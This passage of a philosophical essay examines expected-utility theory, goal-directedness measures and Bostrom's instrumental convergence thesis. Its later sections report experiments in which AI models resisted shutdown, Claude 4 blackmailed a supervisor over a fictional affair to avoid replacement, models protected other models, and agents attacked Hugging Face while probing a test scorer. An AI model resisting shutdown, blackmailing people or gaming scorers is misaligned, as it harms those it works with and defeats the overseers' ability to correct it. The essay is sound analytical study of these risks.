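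Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) describes agents that the theory excludes. Suppose an agent can have 5 for certain, or take a gamble with a 0.6 chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. These numbers measure how much it values the outcomes. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so an agent that maximises expected utility will take it. Buchak allows an agent to give less weight to the chance of doing better. For an option with two possible outcomes, her formula is

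value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is just expected utility. If r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 0 + 0.36 × 10 = 3.6, and the agent will take the sure 5. Buchak thinks both agents can be instrumentally rational, because they have different but permissible views about how far a chance of doing well makes up for a risk of doing badly.

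A defender of expected utility might reply that the agent may mind losing the gamble and ending up with nothing when it could have had 5. If it values that outcome at less than −2.5, the gamble's expected utility is below 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 5, and the agent should refuse it. But if we can always add such details after seeing what an agent chose, the theory is compatible with any choice. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to whatever it in fact does.

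So expected utility theory is neutral among goals only if we allow any description of the outcomes, and then it predicts nothing. If we decide beforehand that all that matters is how much sand is counted, the theory makes predictions, but it excludes agents that care about sand in Buchak's way.

### Whether capable agents must maximise it

Some people think that capable agents would have to maximise expected utility anyway, because others could exploit them if they didn't. Buchak's theory provides an example. Suppose an agent that squares probabilities will get 10 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent will get either the sure 5 or the gamble, depending on which one it has signed up for. The two plans are worth:

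| Plan for tails | Value before the toss | Value once the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 5 | 5 + 0.5² × 5 = 6.25 | 5 |
| Gamble | 0.8² × 10 = 6.4 | 3.6 |

If the agent has chosen the sure 5, it will pay 0.1 before the toss to switch to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, it will pay another 0.1 to switch back. The agent gains nothing from paying, whichever way the coin lands.

However, the agent can avoid this loss without maximising expected utility. If it is resolute, it will stick to the gamble after the coin lands tails. If it is sophisticated, it will foresee that it would switch back, and won't pay the first time.

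Elliott Thornley makes a similar point in *There are no coherence theorems* about agents that can't compare all their options. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album, and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. She isn't indifferent between the egg and the album, because then she would prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. She violates an axiom called completeness, so we can't represent her as maximising expected utility. She might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But she can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Thornley shows that if her preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades, this policy never requires her to act against her preferences.

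An artificial agent could have a similar gap in its preferences between calculating more digits of pi and leaving people in peace. The prospect of a few extra digits might not make it prefer calculating, and we couldn't predict its choice from its preferences alone.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model behaviour, but he gives other reasons for doubt. Nobody has shown that agents who violate another axiom, continuity, can be led into a guaranteed loss. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of some terrible outcome. This may seem excessive, but the agent avoids a risk in return, so the payment isn't simply a loss.

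Avoiding exploitation also has drawbacks, such as the computation it requires. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can give them circular preferences, yet companies survive fierce competition. An agent that satisfied all the axioms would still be vulnerable to fraud and threats. Bales concludes that efforts to make agents competent will probably bring them somewhat closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly accepts only that there is some pressure in this direction.

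Thornley and Bales both ask what capable agents will be like, not which preferences are rational. We could accept either of their answers without deciding whether Buchak is right about rationality.

### What depends on the rule

Some predictions don't depend on which of these rules an agent follows. If an agent either achieves its goal or fails, it will prefer whichever plan is more likely to succeed, because squaring two probabilities doesn't change which is larger. In the earlier example, an agent that cared about only one island would accept up to a 37.5 per cent chance of losing everything to increase its power. It would accept the same risk on Buchak's theory if it judged the whole plan at once.

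The rule matters more when an agent can achieve its goal to a greater or lesser degree. The agent described earlier could calculate a million digits of pi for certain, but if it maximises expected utility, it will try to seize the world's computers for a 1 per cent chance of a billion. If it squares probabilities instead, the attempt is worth only 0.0001 × 1 billion = 100,000 digits to it, so it will stay with the computers it has.

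Risk aversion can also make an agent want more resources. Bostrom's paperclip agent is 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded, and success is worth 1 to it. Removing all its doubt would be worth 0.01 if it maximises expected utility. If it is risk-averse and squares probabilities, the value rises to 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so it would give up almost twice as much to be certain.

For the simplest predictions, we need only assume that an agent will take a better chance of success when it can do so without giving anything up. Even this isn't true of every possible agent, since one that considers only the worst possible outcome doesn't care whether its chance of success is 0.5 or 0.9. To predict how much an agent will risk for resources, we need to know its actual attitude to risk, but we don't need to decide whether that attitude is rational.

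### Ends that designers impose

We also need to know what it means for an artificial system to have a goal. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, answers this with Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An acorn grows into an oak because of its own nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie treats AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends come from the people who design, train and use them.

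Fourie thinks instrumental goals can arise in two ways. One is through what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, which is what must be true for an end to come about. A house, for example, requires bricks and beams. Similarly, to pursue an end for a long time where resources are scarce, a system may have to acquire some, even if nobody asked it to.

The other way is by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, an unusual request from a user might combine with some feature of the system's training to produce behaviour that nobody intended and that the system's end doesn't require.

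Fourie notes that hypothetical necessity is a relation between an end and its conditions, and not yet a claim about practical reason. A house needs bricks whether or not anyone has reason to build it. This supports the predictive reading but isn't enough for a prediction. A bed has to be stable if people are to sleep on it, but it does nothing to make itself stable. To predict what a system will do, we also need the claim that it tends to do what its end requires, and this has to come from facts about how the system works.

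The convergence thesis also requires less than necessity. Most of the means on Bostrom's list would help an agent without being indispensable, just as Ana's ticket helped her while she could still row.

It may also be hard to say which end people have imposed. Fourie points out that a system's training objective may differ from what its users want. The agent that learned to open chests with keys came to collect keys for their own sake, which was probably not what anyone wanted. To predict what it would do in a room full of keys, we need to know what it was disposed to pursue, whatever its designers intended.

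Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals instead of trying to eliminate them, because these goals are features of complex artefacts and not faults. This seems right about instrumental goals in general, since any system that takes means to an end will have some. But designers may still be able to eliminate a particular one. Whether a goal is necessary depends on the end, the time available and the surroundings, so changing any of these may make it unnecessary. Fourie suggests shortening the period over which systems plan, partly for this reason. If Sia had to finish by tonight, she would have no use for a lamp factory that took a year to build.

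## Whether AI systems reason from final goals

Shortening the period over which a system plans matters only if the system plans at all, and the convergence thesis applies only to systems that have goals and choose means to them. Most of the evidence so far comes from language models, programs that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The reasons at issue are again explanatory, because the question is what makes these systems act as they do.

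### Signs of a goal

Suppose an observer has watched Ana take the ferry to an island every Friday. She may want to be on the island, or she may board the ferry out of habit, and he can't tell which until something changes. If she wants to be on the island and the ferry breaks down, she will look for another way across. If she decides to visit a different island, she will take a different boat. If she has already spent the week on the island, she will stay there on Friday, but if she rides out of habit, she might board the ferry anyway.

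Imitation is harder to rule out than habit. Language models learn from text by people, who mostly do what their goals require, so a model might act like someone who wants to reach an island without having that goal itself. A perfect imitation would pass all of these tests. This doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to predict what the model will do, as long as the imitation is reliable. But that observer should expect the model to do what people or fictional characters would do in its place, even when that doesn't serve the goal.

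Ambiguous instructions can also make a system seem to have a goal it lacks. If someone tells a system to finish a job and to stop when asked, and then asks it to stop halfway through, the system has to guess which instruction matters more. If it carries on, it may look as if it wants to survive when it has only guessed wrong. Researchers can check this by making the instructions clearer.

A system could pass all these tests even if its goal weren't final, just as the miser and the person who wanted a house both saved for years.

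### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a formal measure. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes either left or right. To measure how far the mouse is directed at the cheese, we:

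1. Write the suspected goal as a utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Find, for every level of success the mouse could have, the way of behaving that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. These are models of agents that have the goal but differ in competence.
3. Take whichever model best predicts the mouse, and see how much better it does than a random guess.

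For a single decision, the measure is

MEG = max E[log π\*(D | S) − log(1/n)]

where S is the position of the cheese, D is the mouse's move, n is the number of possible moves, and π\* is one of the models from step 2. E is the average over what the mouse really does, and "max" selects the best model.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives this move a probability of 0.8, so the score is

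0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the cheese's location predicts the behaviour of both equally well. A system that can't affect whether it gets the cheese always scores 0.

However, a mouse that selects means and one with a reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese both score 0.69 in this corridor. Their scores would differ only in a maze where the smell sometimes led to a dead end. The measure also doesn't distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one that always accompanies it. If the mouse carries the cheese to its young, "getting cheese" and "feeding the young" predict the same moves until the young leave the nest. A high score is therefore evidence that a system has some goal, but not that the goal is final.

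*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and raises conceptual and technical problems for the definition that MacDermott and colleagues use. It also criticizes attempts to find goals inside a system, which require researchers to look for objectives that nobody has specified. Even if the paper is right, this may not matter much for prediction. An observer who expects the mouse to go to the cheese, and is usually right, doesn't need there to be an objective fact about its goals. But his description of the mouse has to keep working in situations he hasn't seen, and a score from one corridor is little evidence that it will.

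### How hard models try

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only the second kind of failure as a lack of goal-directedness. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

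where each result is an average over many attempts. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. If random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17, and its towers average 16.5, then its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A clumsy model that does its best can still score 1.

Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's abilities by testing it separately on each part of the task. In one test, the model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by about 10 per cent, so it had to repeat them to get a good estimate. Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while the program sometimes replaced its action with a random one or showed it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

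In a spring 2025 test of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. One model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the models and not just the tower-building task.

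These models seem to have dropped a useful means too early, whereas Bostrom's examples might lead us to expect relentless pursuit. But Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to be brief and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring may be serving a second goal, as Ana does when she saves the price of a ticket. The evaluation covers only goals stated in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether a model has final goals of its own. It also left out models that reason at length before answering, which have since become standard, because they often invented the program's replies.

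Some of the weaker models also got stuck in a habit of repeating the same measurement, which looks like persistence if we only count measurements. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour by changing the value of the outcome, because habits respond much less to the change.

### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether a model drops a means that no longer helps. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, move through a grid of squares to a goal square. The model did about equally well when they rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. So it changed where it went when the goal moved, rather than just repeating the same sequence of moves.

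They then added a key to the grid.

| Grid | Runs in which the model took the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is no door | 17% | 98.9% |
| The key lies on one of two equally short routes | 67.3% | 71.4% |

With the door in place, the model treated the key as an instrumental goal that it had inferred from its task, although the instructions explained what keys and doors were for. When there was no door, it mostly ignored the key, but the figure was still 17 per cent, and three-quarters of its wrong moves on that grid were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this behaviour came from habit or imitation rather than from a final or instrumental goal. On the grid with two routes, taking the key carried no penalty. The model reached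 the goal slightly more often when there was no key, in 75.5 per cent of runs, but with only about a hundred pairs of runs this difference could easily be chance.

The weak definition of an agent requires a system to represent its circumstances as well as to act, and the study offers some evidence that the model does represent them. The researchers trained small programs to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions showed walls imprecisely but placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal, much as the gin drinker's mistake came from a false belief about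 the bottle.

It is less clear that the model uses the map to choose its moves. In preliminary experiments, changing the activity in a single layer of the network did not affect the model's behavior, and only changing every layer at once did. The model might contain the map without using it in the way the reconstruction suggests.

### Resisting shutdown

Survival comes first on Bostrom's list of means, so researchers have looked for signs that models try to avoid being switched off. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known experiments in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

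In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports Palisade's later study of thirteen models. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they gave Grok 4 a clearer instruction, to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, it still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when they added that this instruction took priority over all others.

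Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives very different figures for Grok 4, reporting that its resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter instructions. The difference may be due to Palisade putting its instructions sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the system prompt, the background instructions that a developer writes. In either case, small changes in wording or position had large effects on what the models did.

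Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about their instructions. Their paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
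| Advance instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The first figure overstates the model's resistance, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early. Whenever the model failed to comply in the second condition, its written reasoning mentioned the need to finish its task or save its work. The reasoning also often raised the possibility that getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle. The clearer instructions worked equally well on o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

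The last row of the table is the most informative because it shows that the model stopped resisting once staying on could no longer help with the task. If survival had been a final goal, the model would have had as much reason to resist after the maths problems as during them. This is good evidence against a strong final goal of survival, at least in these models and this setting. It fits with the model having inferred survival as an instrumental goal from its task, since it had to keep running to hand in its answers.

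Palisade's researchers largely agree. They told critics that ambiguous instructions couldn't be the whole explanation, because some resistance remained even after they made the instructions as clear as they could. Live Science reports that they think the most likely cause is reinforcement learning, which may have taught some models to put finishing tasks above following instructions. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer wording in its own version of the experiment and found that it worked less well than wording written by DeepMind's researchers.

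It isn't obvious whether a model with this training would have finishing tasks as a final goal or merely do it out of habit. A rigid habit wouldn't respond much to instructions, and a one-sentence instruction removed GPT-5's resistance. Grok 4's behavior looks more like a habit, but even its resistance almost disappeared under the strongest instruction that Thorstad describes.

One of Palisade's tests, however, gives some evidence that survival itself mattered to the models. They resisted shutdown more often when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. But Palisade acknowledged that the warning was far-fetched, and a model that took it for fiction might have acted like a threatened machine in a story.

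### Confusion or convergence

Some readers thought Google DeepMind's reply missed the point. One argued that a model that resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task is reasoning exactly as the convergence thesis describes. This reader added that clear instructions prevent the resistance only because following them is a stronger goal for the model than finishing the task, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful means in advance.

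A respondent distinguished two kinds of convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists because of particular facts about its current task. In the general kind, training has made it inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The respondent thought that instruction-following and narrow convergence were enough to explain the results, so the results were not evidence of general convergence. The first reader denied that the two kinds were distinct. In his view, calling survival a convergent goal just means that it is useful for many tasks, and a more capable model will notice this more often.

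The reader seems right about what Bostrom's thesis requires. Bostrom never claimed that artificial agents would value survival for its own sake, so evidence that they don't isn't evidence against his thesis. But resistance during one kind of task doesn't show that models will resist in pursuit of "a wide range" of goals. To support the thesis, researchers would need to find the same reasoning across many tasks, in cases where the instructions couldn't explain it.

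Thorstad is cautious for similar reasons. He points out that Palisade studied a single task in which nothing harmful would happen if the model kept running, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene, but denies that this gives us much reason to expect them to resist when their actions would lead to a catastrophe. A model that keeps running to finish a maths problem may care enough about people to stop when continuing would harm them, and the experiments don't test whether it does.

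### Threats, loyalty and scores

A study of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment produced more alarming behaviour. In the case Thorstad describes, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

The threat was plainly a means of avoiding shutdown, but it doesn't show why the model would try to avoid it. If the shutdown would have interrupted a task, the explanation might be the same as in the maths experiments. Anthropic therefore also tested versions in which replacing the model did not conflict with its assigned goal, and some models still resorted to blackmail. An instrumental goal inferred from the task explains these cases poorly, since the task would go ahead without the model.

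This is probably the best evidence in any of these experiments for survival as a final goal, but it is still not very strong, because imitation could also explain it. The model learns about a secret affair and a deadline together, as in the plot of a thriller, and a model that has read many thrillers may continue the plot. It would help to know whether models still try to avoid replacement in duller settings. Google DeepMind's experiment had a much duller setting, and the warning about replacement made no difference there.

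Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models, more often when they knew that the others existed. Keeping another model running doesn't obviously help a model stay on or finish its own task, so this behaviour is weak evidence that models have self-preservation as an instrumental goal. The researchers suggest that the models might be reproducing patterns in human data, since people often protect others, or that they might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Such an aversion would be something like a final goal, but the reported results don't seem to favour this explanation over the first.

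In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. Knowing how a scorer works is useful to an agent that wants to pass, so this supports the view that the agents had an instrumental goal, which they inferred from their task. It doesn't show whether they wanted to pass for its own sake.
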